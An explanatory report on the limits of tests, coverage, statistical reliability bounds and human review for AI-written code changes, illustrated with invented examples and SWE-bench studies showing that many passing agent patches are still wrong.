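# What tests and local checks guarantee when reviewing AI-written code changes

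## How AI-written changes are reviewed, and the terms used here

In code review, a second person examines an edit to a program before it becomes part of the program. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) traces the formal version to 1976, when Fagan introduced inspections with a moderator, set roles and face-to-face meetings. Fagan reported that inspections could find most errors before testing began, up to 80% in some cases, but they were designed more for thoroughness than speed. Contributors to open-source projects such as Linux and Apache could not attend meetings, so they emailed each other patches. Since GitHub launched in 2008, the usual way to submit edits for review has been the pull request, which shows a proposed set of edits line by line against the old version, with a discussion thread and an approval button. Most projects also run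 automated tests on a pull request before anyone reads it.

Changes written by coding agents (AI systems that edit code, run commands and submit changes with little human help) now go through the same review process. Reviewers often accept an agent's change because the tests pass and the lines they read look right, without understanding the whole program. How far such an acceptance can be trusted depends on what each step of the review can detect.

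### The procedure

A developer gives an agent a task, such as fixing a reported bug. The agent edits the program, often adds tests, and opens a pull request with a description of the work. An automated system, usually called continuous integration (CI), builds the edited program and runs the project's tests on it. A reviewer then reads some of the edited lines and checks a few conditions that seem important. If nothing looks wrong, the reviewer approves the change and someone merges it into the version that everyone else builds on.

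GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, the instructions for the company's own agent, describes two steps that require a person before a merge. By default, CI does not run on the agent's edits until someone has inspected them and clicked a button, because CI scripts can have access to secrets. Where a project requires approvals, approval from the developer Copilot asked for a review does not count, so another reviewer has to approve as well. GitHub also asks for a thorough check, but the mechanism does not measure thoroughness, so an approval given after forty seconds counts as much as one given after an hour.

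To *spot-check* a change is to read only a chosen part of it. Some merged agent changes get no human review, although Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* that their share fell from over half in mid-2025 toward about 14% by early 2026.

### A payment that goes through twice

Take an invented example. An online shop has a function, `pay`, which asks a payment service to subtract an amount from a customer's balance. Now and then the network is slow, the request times out and the order fails. A developer asks an agent to make payments survive timeouts, and the agent submits this:

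```python
def pay(customer, amount):
    for attempt in range(3):
        try:
            return service.debit(customer, amount)
        except Timeout:
            continue    # no answer in time, try again
    raise PaymentFailed
```

The service's `debit` function, which the agent didn't change, rejects any amount larger than the balance and handles one request at a time. The project has three tests. In the first, a customer with 100 pays 30 and ends with 70. In the second, a customer with 20 tries to pay 30 and still has 20. The agent wrote the third for the new loop. In it, a stand-in for the payment service times out on the first request without subtracting anything, then answers the second, and a customer with 100 again ends with 70. All three tests pass. The reviewer also reads `debit`, sees that it compares the amount with the balance just before subtracting, correctly concludes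 that no call can push a balance below zero, and approves the change.

Some weeks later, the service subtracts 30 from a balance of 100, but its response is lost. `pay` times out and resends the request, so the service subtracts another 30. The customer has 40 left instead of 70, though the balance was never negative and `pay` returned normally.

Leach's *Designing robust and predictable APIs with idempotency*, written for the payment company Stripe, lists three ways a network call can fail: the connection never opens, the call fails midway, or the call succeeds but the connection drops before the response arrives. The caller often cannot tell whether the operation went through. Amazon's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* states that calls with side effects are unsafe to retry unless they are idempotent, meaning that repeating the call has no further effect.

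The usual fix is an idempotency key. The caller creates a unique ID for the payment and sends it with every attempt. If the service has already completed a payment with that ID, it returns the stored response without charging again. In the example, the agent would have to create the ID before the loop. If it created the ID inside the loop, each attempt would have a new ID and the customer would still pay twice, but the presence of a key could reassure a reviewer that the problem was fixed.

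The *fault* here is the mistake in the code that makes the loop resend a request that is unsafe to resend. It is present from the merge onward and does no harm on most days. A *failure* is a run in which the program does something it should not, such as the run with the lost answer. The distinction comes from work on dependable systems, where the standard reference is *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues. They also use "error" for the bad internal state between the fault and the failure, here the stored balance of 40. The software engineering glossary of the IEEE, an engineers' association, instead uses "error" for what Avižienis and colleagues call a "fault", as *The landscape of software failure cause models* (2016) points out.

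That 2016 paper defines a software fault as a minimal set of deviations from correct code whose execution can trigger an error. More than one correct program can be close to the faulty one. In the example, a developer could change `pay` to include a key, if the service already supports keys, or change the service to refuse a second charge for the same order. The fault therefore has no single location, and a reviewer who reads only one of the two functions may see nothing wrong with it.

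An *oracle* is whatever decides whether a test's result is right. In the three tests, it is the expected balance (70, 20 and 70). *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, describes the difficulty of telling correct from incorrect behaviour for a given input. Where no automated oracle exists, a person has to judge. A test that only checked that `pay` returned without an error would have passed even on the run that charged the customer twice. The agent's oracle was stronger because it checked the balance, but a passing test is evidence only about the runs that were made, and in those runs the stand-in service never lost an answer after subtracting the money.

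"No balance falls below zero" is a *local invariant*, a condition that a reader can check by looking at one function or data structure alone, in this case `debit`. "Each order leads to exactly one charge" is a *global property*, which concerns the whole program or its behaviour over time and can't be checked by reading any single place in the code. It depends on the loop, where the program creates the key, whether and for how long the service stores keys, and whatever calls `pay`. For example, a customer who gets an error page and clicks "buy" again may start a new loop with a new key. The double charge happened because `debit` was called twice, even though each call kept the local invariant.

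The agent's edit is a *passing-but-wrong change*, one that passes its tests and still contains a fault. The edit also passed every other check in the review, so the fault is also a *surviving fault*. This report is about honest errors like this one. An author, human or AI, who works against the checks weakens every guarantee discussed here.

### Three kinds of evidence

When the reviewer approved the retry change, the support for it varied widely in quality. The test report covered only three runs, each checked against an expected balance. The condition on `debit` covered every run, including untested ones, but concerned only negative balances. The remaining support was an impression based on the loop being short, its comment being sensible, and retrying after a timeout being common practice.

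That impression is some evidence, since tidy code may well be right more often than messy code. How strong the evidence is depends on the author. A reviewer who knows a colleague also knows which parts of the program that colleague tends to rush, and can ask about an odd line. JetBrains' *Our Framework for Reviewing AI-Generated Code* (2026), based on a design study with 17 practitioners and a follow-up survey of 43, argues that reviewers lose both aids when a language model writes the code. Every line comes with the same apparent confidence, so routine login code and a shaky database migration read alike. The samples are small and JetBrains sells programming tools, but the retry loop fits this description, since its dangerous line looks no different from the others.

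Many reviewers say they keep these kinds of evidence apart. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners in 31 countries matched questions about human-written and AI-written pull requests, including what most often convinces them that they have verified a change enough to approve it.

| What is enough to approve | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
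| Tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| The reviewer can reason through all critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| An explanation from the people involved, or the description | 15.9% | 8.8% |

After correction, the drop in the last row was not statistically significant, but the other two shifts were. Respondents also said they run or inspect tests more often for AI-written logic (65.0% against 52.1%), so they seem to use tests more but be less willing to rely on them alone. If part of a change is still uncertain when time runs out, 43.9% would block an AI-written change, compared with 19.4% for a human-written one. Asked to explain, 158 respondents described AI-written changes as harder to approve, 46 of them because such code can look convincing and still be wrong. Twenty-five answers, some of them among those 46, complained of weak or misleading tests and explanations.

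These are stated standards, and reviewers may be less strict in practice. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a code revision labelled as human or AI work. The label had no statistically supported effect, but more complex code led developers to accept more of the incorrect revisions. In the payment example, "reasoning through all critical cases" protects the customer only if the reviewer thinks to include the lost answer.

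### Why reviewers stop short of full understanding

The most obvious reason is volume. In November 2026, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reported a survey by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, 325 of whom completed it. CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells AI code review and benefits from a finding that human review cannot keep up.

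Half of the respondents said that the number of pull requests per developer had risen by at least 25% since they adopted AI coding tools, and 67% said that pull requests had grown in size. Because these increases multiply, 25% more pull requests, each 20% longer (an illustrative figure), would mean 50% more code to read. About 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software.

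Only 26% of respondents were very confident that they understand AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. Another 58% said they understand the intent but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly check that the code runs and passes its tests. Yet 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-written code before merging it. These figures suggest that people do read the changes, but often without fully understanding them. For a fault like the double charge, the most relevant figure may be the 18% who said reviewers regularly have enough context to judge how a change affects the architecture and how far the damage could spread if it goes wrong.

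It is hard to say how far to trust the percentages. Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey 2027* reports a similar problem, with 76% of developers unable to verify AI-written code fast enough, but Sonar sells code-checking tools, so its survey is hardly independent. The open answers that Rahman and colleagues collected are better evidence of what the problem is, though not necessarily of its size. Of the 158 people who found AI-written changes harder to approve, 64 mentioned missing project context and 42 mentioned scope, volume or overload.

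Behind the load is a change in who pays. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, argue that agents make a patch cheaper to produce without necessarily making it cheaper to review. Agarwal and colleagues, who built a causal theory of review from 3,100 blog posts and forum threads, describe what practitioners say happens next: reviewers under load skim, and polished code makes skimming feel safe. (Their material is what practitioners argue in public, not measured behaviour, and they present the theory as something to test.)

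Some of the obstacles they describe would remain even if reviewers had more time. With a human author, a reviewer can compare the code with what the author meant it to do. An agent's change often comes without a recorded rationale, so the reviewer has to infer its purpose from the code and then judge the code against that inferred purpose. For example, a reviewer who infers from the retry loop that the code should retry until it succeeds will find that the code does so, even if the change was meant to do something else.

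Shallow review also makes later reviews harder. Agarwal and colleagues use the term "comprehension debt" for the understanding a team fails to build when it merges code nobody has read closely. The reviewer who approved the retry without finding out what the payment service does after a timeout still won't know when reviewing the next change, which adds automatic refunds.

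## What a passing test suite proves

A passing test suite proves only that the tested build did nothing the tests' checks reject, on the inputs and in the environment used for those runs.

"This build" means the version that CI put together, with whatever library versions it downloaded that day. If a colleague merges another change an hour later, nobody has yet run the two changes together. The environment can also matter in ways the developers don't know about. Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, describes a developer who had tried to avoid any dependency on GPS signals in a piece of moderately critical software, and who assured assessors that it had none. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working as intended. Tests run with a good GPS signal could have kept passing indefinitely.

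Staats, Whalen and Heimdahl (2011) point out in *Programs, Tests, and Oracles* that a passing test shows the program is correct on the tested input only if the test's oracle is *sound*. The oracle is the check that decides whether the test passes, and it is sound if it accepts only correct behaviour. They consider sound oracles rare in practice, since an oracle may check only some of the program's outputs and stored data. For example, payment tests that check only balances would still pass if a code change also sent the customer two receipts.

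An incomplete oracle rejects some correct results. Staats and colleagues describe a test that expects exactly 1⅓ and rejects 1.3334, even though 1.3334 is accurate enough for the application. Such false alarms waste time but let no faults through.

### A wrong program for any set of tests

Nothing stronger follows from the pass alone, because for any finite set of tests someone can write a wrong program that passes all of them. Suppose `correct` is a function that returns the right number for every input, and `tested` is the list of inputs in the test suite. Then this function passes the suite:

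```python
def wrong(x):
    if x in tested:
        return correct(x)
    return correct(x) + 1
```

A program can pass every test by storing the expected answers for the tested inputs, yet give a wrong answer on every other input. Adding a million tests doesn't rule this out, because a program can store the longer list too. Only testing every possible input would rule it out, and SWEBOK's *Software Testing*, a chapter of a standard guide to software engineering, treats a complete set of tests as infinite for practical purposes.

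No honest author writes a function like `wrong`, but honest mistakes can have the same effect. Here is a function that is supposed to recognise leap years:

```python
def is_leap(year):
    if year % 4 == 0:
        return True
    return False
```

A leap-year function that checks only whether a year is divisible by 4 gives the right answer for 2000, 2023 and 2024, years many people would think to test. It is wrong for 1900 and 2100, because a year divisible by 100 is a leap year only if it is also divisible by 400. The function is correct for every year from 1901 to 2099, so a suite could test all 199 of those years and pass without revealing the bug.

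Dijkstra (1970), in *Notes on Structured Programming*, illustrated the limits of testing with a computer his university had bought, which had a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit integers. There are 2^54 such multiplications, and trying them all at some tens of microseconds each would take more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform only a negligible fraction of them in its working life, but nobody could know in advance which ones, so all of them had to be right. He concluded that nobody can convincingly demonstrate the correctness of a mechanism while treating it as a black box. His famous remark that testing can show "the presence of bugs, but never" their absence comes a few paragraphs later as a corollary, and in that context it is an argument for looking inside the program.

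Taken literally, the remark is a little too strong. An essay named after it, *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, notes that tests do prove the absence of bugs on the inputs tested, and on all inputs when there are few enough to try every one. (The first of these exceptions again needs a sound oracle.)

### Rules for choosing the tests

The construction above starts with a fixed set of tests and produces a wrong program that passes them. A reviewer starts with a program and has to choose the tests. Every wrong program fails on at least one input, so a single test would expose it if someone knew which one to run. In the 1970s, researchers asked whether a general rule could find such tests.

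Goodenough and Gerhart (1975), in *Toward a theory of test data selection*, proved that properly structured tests can, in principle, demonstrate the absence of errors. Their theory concerns test criteria. A criterion is a rule that a set of tests must satisfy to count as thorough, such as "run every line at least once". They asked for two properties, which Zhu, Hall and May, in *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*, a survey from 1997, explain as consistency and meaningfulness:

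- A criterion is *reliable* for a program if all the test sets that satisfy it agree: either the program passes every one of them or it fails every one.
- A criterion is *valid* for a program if, whenever the program is wrong, at least one test set that satisfies the criterion exposes the mistake.

If a criterion is both valid and reliable, one passing test set that satisfies it proves the program correct. If the program were wrong, validity would guarantee that at least one test set satisfying the criterion fails, and reliability would guarantee that they all fail, including the one that passed.

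For the leap-year function, a criterion can be valid or reliable without being both. The rule "test one year divisible by 4 and one that isn't" is valid because some sets that satisfy it, such as {1900, 2023}, fail and expose the fault. It is unreliable because other sets, such as {2023, 2024}, pass. The rule "test any years from 1901 to 2099" is reliable because every set that satisfies it passes, but it isn't valid because none of those sets exposes the fault. The rule "include 1900" is both valid and reliable, but only someone who already suspected a problem with the century rule would think of it.

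Howden (1976), in *Reliability of the Path Analysis Testing Strategy*, called a test set "reliable" if it exposes an error whenever there is one, which amounts to both of Goodenough and Gerhart's properties together. He proved that no computable procedure produces a reliable test set for every program.

No computable procedure can produce, for every program, a finite set of tests that is certain to expose any error. For any computation M, we can write a function `f(n)` that runs M for n steps, then returns 1 if M has stopped by then and 0 if it hasn't. If the specification is that `f` should always return 0, then `f` is correct exactly when M never stops. If a procedure could always produce a finite set of tests certain to expose any error in `f`, we could find out whether M ever stops by running those tests, each of which finishes. Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can answer that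 question for every M, so the test-choosing procedure cannot exist either. Good test sets may still exist for particular programs or restricted classes of programs, and people may be able to find them.

Weyuker and Ostrand (1980) showed in *Theories of Program Testing and the Application of Revealing Subdomains* that reliability and validity aren't independent, because every criterion has at least one of them for any given program. If a criterion is not valid for a program, the program is wrong but passes every test set that satisfies the criterion. Those test sets all give the same result, so the criterion is reliable.

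So either property alone is of little use. Whether a criterion has both depends on which faults the program contains, which the tester is still trying to find out, and can change when someone fixes one of them. Weyuker and Ostrand proposed working with smaller groups of inputs instead. They called a group *revealing* if the program handles either all of its members correctly or none of them, so testing one member is enough to check the whole group. For `is_leap`, the years divisible by 100 but not by 400 form such a group.

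Finding these groups is the hard part. Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, compare defining them after the fault is known to shooting an arrow and then painting the target where it lands. They also consider an ideal case in which all inputs in a group have the same required output and the same actual output. One test from every nonempty group would then prove the program correct. But to know which groups are empty, the tester has to show that no input falls into a group where the actual and required outputs differ, which already proves the program correct.

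### What coverage shows

According to Zhu and colleagues, research turned from ideal criteria to practical approximations after these results. The best known are measures of code coverage, and many projects report one of them on every pull request. *Statement coverage* requires the tests to execute every statement at least once. *Branch coverage* requires them to take every possible jump from one place in the code to another. For example, if an `if` has no `else`, one test that makes the condition true executes every statement but never takes the jump that skips the body. *Path coverage* requires the tests to follow every complete route from the start of the program to its end. That soon becomes impossible, because twenty independent `if` statements in a row give 2^20 routes, over a million.

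The function `pay` from the previous section is small enough for full path coverage. If a refusal counts as an answer, its three attempts give four paths: an answer on the first, second, or third attempt, or no answer. The project's three tests follow only the first two of these paths, so a coverage report would show that no test had reached the last line, `raise PaymentFailed`.

Suppose the agent adds the two missing tests, one in which the stand-in for the payment service times out twice and then answers, and one in which it times out three times. Both pass, and `pay` now has complete statement, branch and path coverage. But it still charges customers twice when an answer is lost. A request that times out before the service subtracts the money follows the same path through `pay` as one that times out afterwards. The two cases differ only in the balance stored by the service, which no measure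 of coverage on `pay` records.

The leap-year function fails for a simpler reason: it omits the century rule. The tests for 2023 and 2024 cover both of its paths, and a coverage tool can't count lines that were never written. Hamlet and Taylor describe missing logic as the most common programming mistake, and consider tests derived from the specification particularly good at finding it. A reviewer can apply this by writing down what the function should do before reading the code.

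Coverage also doesn't measure the oracle, so a suite that runs every line and checks nothing still gets full line coverage. How much this matters depends on the program, and Staats and colleagues construct one where the oracle is decisive. Their program reads a number on each turn of a loop and should output that number on the next turn, but it mistakenly stores double the number. There are 100 possible inputs, from −49 to 50. The table gives the chance that a randomly chosen test set of each kind exposes the fault.

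| Tests | Oracle checks the output only | Oracle also checks the stored value |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 tests that last one turn | 0% | 100% |
| A single test that lasts two turns | 99% | 99.99% |

With an oracle that sees only the output, the hundred short tests miss the fault because the doubled number never reaches the output, while one longer test nearly always finds it. With the stronger oracle, the hundred short tests do slightly better than the long one. Ranking two suites by coverage without considering what their tests check can therefore put them in the wrong order. Zhu and colleagues concluded in 1997 that it was still unclear exactly how meeting a coverage criterion relates to a program's correctness.

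### What a random sample of real use would prove

Sampling is the one way to generalize from inputs that someone ran to inputs that nobody ran. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, describe *operational testing*, in which the test cases have the same statistical properties as the inputs the program will receive in real use.

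Let p be the probability that the program fails on one randomly drawn use. It passes a single test with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests with probability (1 − p)^n. If p is large, a long run without failures would be an extraordinary piece of luck. For a bound at 95% confidence, find the value of p at which a clean run has only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

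The 3 is −ln 0.05 (2.996), rounded. With n = 1,000 passing tests, the bound is 0.3%. A program that fails more often than that would pass all 1,000 tests less than one time in twenty. The probability that this particular program fails less than 0.3% of the time also depends on how reliable it was likely to be before testing, so that probability isn't necessarily 95%.

Lower failure rates and higher confidence both cost more tests:

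| Failure probability to rule out | Passing tests for 95% confidence | Passing tests for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

Ladkin gives the same figures as a rule of thumb: showing that the failure probability is below 10^−x takes 3 × 10^x tests for 95% confidence or 4.6 × 10^x for 99%. The exact number for showing it is below 0.1% with 99% confidence can also come out as 4,602, if a Bayesian calculation starts by treating all failure probabilities as equally likely. In the classical calculation, 4,602 tests are just too few.

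Even a small bound can allow many failures. For a shop that takes a million payments a day, 0.3% is 3,000 failures a day. Suppose that once in 100,000 payments, the payment service subtracts the money but then loses the answer. A random sample of 1,000 payments would have about a 1% chance of including such a case, so the faulty `pay` would almost certainly pass. The 0.3% bound would be true, but about ten customers a day would pay twice.

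For the most demanding systems the numbers become absurd. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a requirement of the kind made of aircraft control, a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets it fails about once in 10^10 hours. They calculated how long testers would have to wait, on average, to see a single failure:

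| Copies tested at the same time | Expected duration of the test |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Even these are underestimates, since a sound statistical conclusion needs more than one failure. Butler and Finelli thought that budgets would rarely cover more than ten copies of such a system. Software alone is much cheaper to copy today, and a million simulated copies would cut the testing time to about fourteen months. The remaining difficulty would be making a million simulators behave like real flights and judging every output correctly.

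They also extrapolated from an earlier experiment, in which removing six bugs from one program had cut its failure probability per input from 0.98 to below 0.001. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years. Testing is more practical for systems that people use rarely and can test fast. If a system receives one input a day in service and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing to the same requirement takes 1.32 years. How much testing can prove depends on the number of uses the testers can try, and most changes in a pull request belong to software with far milder requirements than an aircraft's.

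### Why a regression suite does not earn the bound

Passing 5,000 tests usually doesn't show that a project's software fails less than once in 1,000 uses, even though 5,000 is more than the 4,603 in the table. Most of those tests are regression tests, which a project keeps from earlier work and reruns on every change to check that what used to work still does. They violate the formula's assumptions in several ways.

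Developers write tests for odd cases, for features they have just finished and for bugs that users have reported, so a test suite isn't a random sample of real use. Hamlet and Taylor argue that testing to find failures has little in common with testing to gain confidence, because programs fail in unusual situations that seldom arise in daily use. They add that once someone has fixed the faults that certain tests exposed, there is no reason to think those tests have any further significance. Much of a regression suite consists of such tests, although they still guard against the return of old faults.

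Hand-picked tests are still useful. One deliberate test in which the service subtracts the money and then loses the response finds the double charge every time, while 1,000 random payments would probably miss it. Hamlet and Taylor even say that targeted tests are the only way to attack rare, catastrophic failures. But when such a test passes, the reviewer learns about the case it targets, not how often the code fails in other cases.

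Even random tests have to match future use very closely. Ladkin gives the example of software that enters a maintenance mode, and stops doing its job, whenever it receives a particular combination of inputs. The records of past operation don't contain that combination. A new customer's inputs are the same as the recorded ones except that they occasionally include it, so the customer could not have predicted the failures from the software's long history without any.

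The formula assumes that the program was finished before anyone drew the tests, but a coding agent typically runs the tests while it works and edits the code until they pass. If the agent keeps revising until all 1,000 tests pass, a clean run at the end was certain from the start, and the calculation that made it unlikely for a bad program no longer applies. Tests that the agent has not seen would restore the argument, until the agent starts revising against those too. Strictly speaking, the bound also applies only to the version that passed, so the count starts again with every change, and a busy project may merge several new versions in a day.

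The formula further assumes that the tests are independent, so that each has its own chance of exposing a problem. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, calculate what happens when this is untrue. They use a model with one extra number, λ, the probability that a failure is followed by another failure. The chance of passing n tests in a row becomes

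(1 − p) × (1 − (1 − λ)p / (1 − p))^(n − 1)

When λ equals p, a failure doesn't make the next test more likely to fail, and the expression reduces to (1 − p)^n. When λ is 1, it reduces to 1 − p for any n. A program that fails on 0.3% of uses has a 5% chance of passing 1,000 independent tests. If λ is 0.9, so that failures come in runs of ten on average, the chance rises to 74%, and if λ is 1, it is 99.7%. Salako and Zhao similarly point out that a system with a failure probability above 1 in 10,000 may pass any number of perfectly correlated tests with a probability of up to 0.9999.

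The model describes a sequence of runs, so it applies to a test suite only by analogy, but the analogy is close. Suppose the shop had 1,000 tests of `pay`, all using the stand-in that never loses an answer. If one of them misses the double charge, all of them do, so the 1,000 tests provide no more evidence about this fault than one would.

Salako and Zhao also consider an assessor who mostly believes that the tests are independent, but sees a 5% chance that their results are positively correlated and a 5% chance that they are negatively correlated. They calculate the lowest confidence in the software that these beliefs allow. As tests pass, this confidence rises at first, then peaks and falls towards zero. Good software produces a very long run without failures, but so do tests that are too easy or an oracle that misses failures. After enough passes, the assessor can no longer rule out these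 explanations by running more tests of the same kind. The fall towards zero is a worst case, because the calculation assumes the most damaging form of the assessor's doubts, so it doesn't mean that a reviewer should trust a program less after every pass.

The result is also less severe if the program might have no faults at all. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows that the lowest confidence then settles at a fixed level. If an assessor begins 70% sure that the software is free of faults and sees a 5% chance that the tests are positively correlated, the paper's formula gives a level of about 93%. More passing tests of the same kind will not raise it, so the assessor needs other evidence, such as a reason to believe that the tests are hard enough. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference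 Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) cites this work for the general point that small departures from independence can have a large effect.

The last assumption is that the oracle detects every failure. In most projects, nobody knows what share d of failures it detects. A clean run of n tests limits p × d, so the bound on p becomes 3/(nd). If the oracle detects one failure in ten, 1,000 passing tests show a failure probability below 3% instead of 0.3%.

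What a passing test suite proves depends a good deal on where the expected results come from. A trusted reference program can be an excellent source for them, but few projects have one. Some tests record what the program does now and fail if that later changes, so they miss any fault that was already there when the recording was made. Often the expected values come from whoever wrote the code, and a coding agent that writes both can put the same misunderstanding into each. An agent that believes every fourth year is a leap year may well pick a good test case, 1900, but it will write that `is_leap(1900)` should return `True`, and the test will pass. A reviewer who knows that 1900 was not a leap year could find this fault from the expected value alone, without reading the function.

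## How often AI-written changes pass the tests and are still wrong

Researchers have measured this mostly on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. For each issue, an AI agent gets the description and the project's code from before the issue was fixed. A grader then runs the project's existing tests and the tests that came with the human fix on the agent's version. If all the tests pass, the change counts as correct.

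The agent never sees the tests that came with the fix, so it can't keep revising its code until they pass. In this respect the benchmark is stricter than an ordinary review. But the developers wrote those tests to check one particular fix, so a different change can pass them and still be wrong.

### What stronger tests find

In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran additional tests on the 11,041 changes from the 30 top-ranked agents at the end of 2025 that had already passed. The additional tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.78%. The leading agent's score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%, moving it from first place to fifth.

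GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, wrote the new tests, using the human fix as the standard of correct behaviour. It first wrote a broad set of extra tests and loosened any that seemed tied to incidental details, such as the exact wording of an error message. A separate program then traced which lines in the same function or class affect the edited lines or depend on them. If a coverage tool showed that the tests had missed any of these lines, GPT-5 added tests that ran them.

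In the second stage, GPT-5 wrote deliberately faulty changes that still passed the project's tests, each exposing a gap in those tests. A majority vote of three AI judgements decided whether each change behaved differently from the human fix. On a sample of 100 changes, the vote agreed with human judgement 98% of the time. GPT-5 then wrote a test that the human fix passes and the faulty change fails.

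One of these variants concerns Astropy, a library for astronomers. Astropy reads a type of data file called QDP, in which the word `NO` marks a missing value. The QDP format ignores the difference between capitals and small letters, but Astropy accepted only capitals. The human fix and the seeded fault differ in one line:

```python
if v.upper() == "NO":         # human fix

if v == "NO" or v == "no":    # seeded fault
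```

The project's tests contained only `NO` and `no`, so both versions passed. If a file contains `No`, the human fix records a missing value, while the faulty version moves to the next branch and tries to read `No` as a number. A coverage report would not reveal the fault, because the existing tests already run this line. A test that includes `No` would distinguish the two versions.

Agents make similar mistakes without being asked to. Django, a web framework, has a "Save as new" button that copies an object. Copying creates an object, so the button should appear for users with permission to add objects, but Django was checking for permission to change them. The human fix checked for permission to add objects instead. An agent using Claude 4 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, required both permissions. The two versions behave differently only for users who can add objects but not change them,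 and no original test included such a user. A reviewer skimming the agent's change would see that it checks for permission to add objects, and could miss that it still requires permission to change them.

Yu and colleagues sorted 100 of the rejected changes by hand. They classed 47 as wrong logic, like the Django change, and 35 as incomplete fixes, which handled the main case but left out others. Only 14 were type mismatches, mishandled boundary cases or off-by-one errors. In one of those, an agent working on Sphinx, a documentation tool, wrote code that printed the Python expression `A[()]` as `A[]`, which isn't valid Python.

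GPT-5's first batch of extra tests lowered the agents' scores by 10.34 percentage points on average. Adding tests for lines that no test had run brought the drop to 11.30 points, and adding tests aimed at seeded faults brought it to 14.56. The seeded-fault tests therefore added more than three points, compared with about one for the tests of unrun lines, as one would expect if running a line does little to show whether its result is right.

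UTBoost, an earlier set of extra tests, rejected only 105 of the same 11,041 changes. The measured share of wrong changes evidently depends a great deal on how thoroughly someone looks for them, and even 19.78% may be too low. The program that traced related lines stopped at the edge of a function or class, so this method could easily miss a fault between two functions, such as the double charge.

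### Tests that require too much

A new test can also reject a change that does everything the issue asked for. The best evidence of how often this happens is OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a 2026 audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark also built from the history of real projects. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and human engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken and withdrew its earlier recommendation to use it.

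Some of the broken tasks had tests that enforced details the description never mentioned. Others had descriptions that left out a requirement or pointed towards the wrong behaviour. In either case, a correct change can fail. Others had tests that checked too little, so an incomplete change could pass. OpenAI says the over-strict tests arise because developers write the tests in a pull request to validate one specific change, not to define what every acceptable solution must do, and often write them after a long discussion with the project's maintainers.

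The stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified carry the same risk because they were derived from the human fixes. In one task, the testing tool pytest crashed when displaying certain values. The human fix also happened to shorten the displayed text to 42 characters, and GPT-5 wrote a test requiring at most 42. Nothing in the issue called for that limit, and the function's normal limit is 240. Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks, found overfitted tests like this one in 53, and corrected them before computing the 19.78%. Excluding those 53 tasks entirely leaves 1,683 rejections, or 15.2% of the passing changes.

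Yu and colleagues made these judgements about their own tests, and some of the tests they kept are open to dispute. One Django issue asked for a new way to pass a database password to another program. The human fix converts the password to text first, but 25 agent changes don't, so they fail a new test in which the password is a number. Yu and colleagues count all 25 as wrong. A careful developer may well want the conversion, but numeric passwords don't appear in their summary of the issue. A fair estimate is that roughly 15 to 20% of all the passing changes were wrong, depending on what one thinks each issue implied.

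The disagreement is much wider for SWE-Bench Pro. Yu and colleagues applied their method to 150 of its tasks, and in 97 of them (64.7%) at least one passing change failed the new tests. OpenAI's engineers picked insufficient tests as the most common problem for only 9.4% of the benchmark. The two figures measure different things, because the first counts a task if any of 13 agents produced one such change, while the second counts only tasks that the filter had already flagged. Part of the gap probably also comes from different ideas of how much a test should check.

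The percentages above are shares of accepted changes. The same data also give a rough miss rate, which is the share of wrong changes that the tests accept. Thirty agents attempting 500 tasks make 15,000 attempts, of which 3,959 failed the original tests. If all of those were faulty, along with the 2,184 that passed the original tests but failed the new ones, the original tests accepted 2,184 of 6,143 faulty changes, or 36%. The lower count of 1,683 gives about 30%.

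The miss rate was much lower for older models. Yu and colleagues also report scores for models working in a simple agent that can only run shell commands, and the last two columns here follow from those scores by the same arithmetic:

| Model | Passes the original tests | Share of passing changes that are wrong | Miss rate of the original tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 23.2% | 27.6% | 7.7% |
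| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 53.6% | 23.9% | 21.6% |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning (2025) | 71.8% | 20.9% | 34.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | 74.4% | 22.0% | 39.0% |

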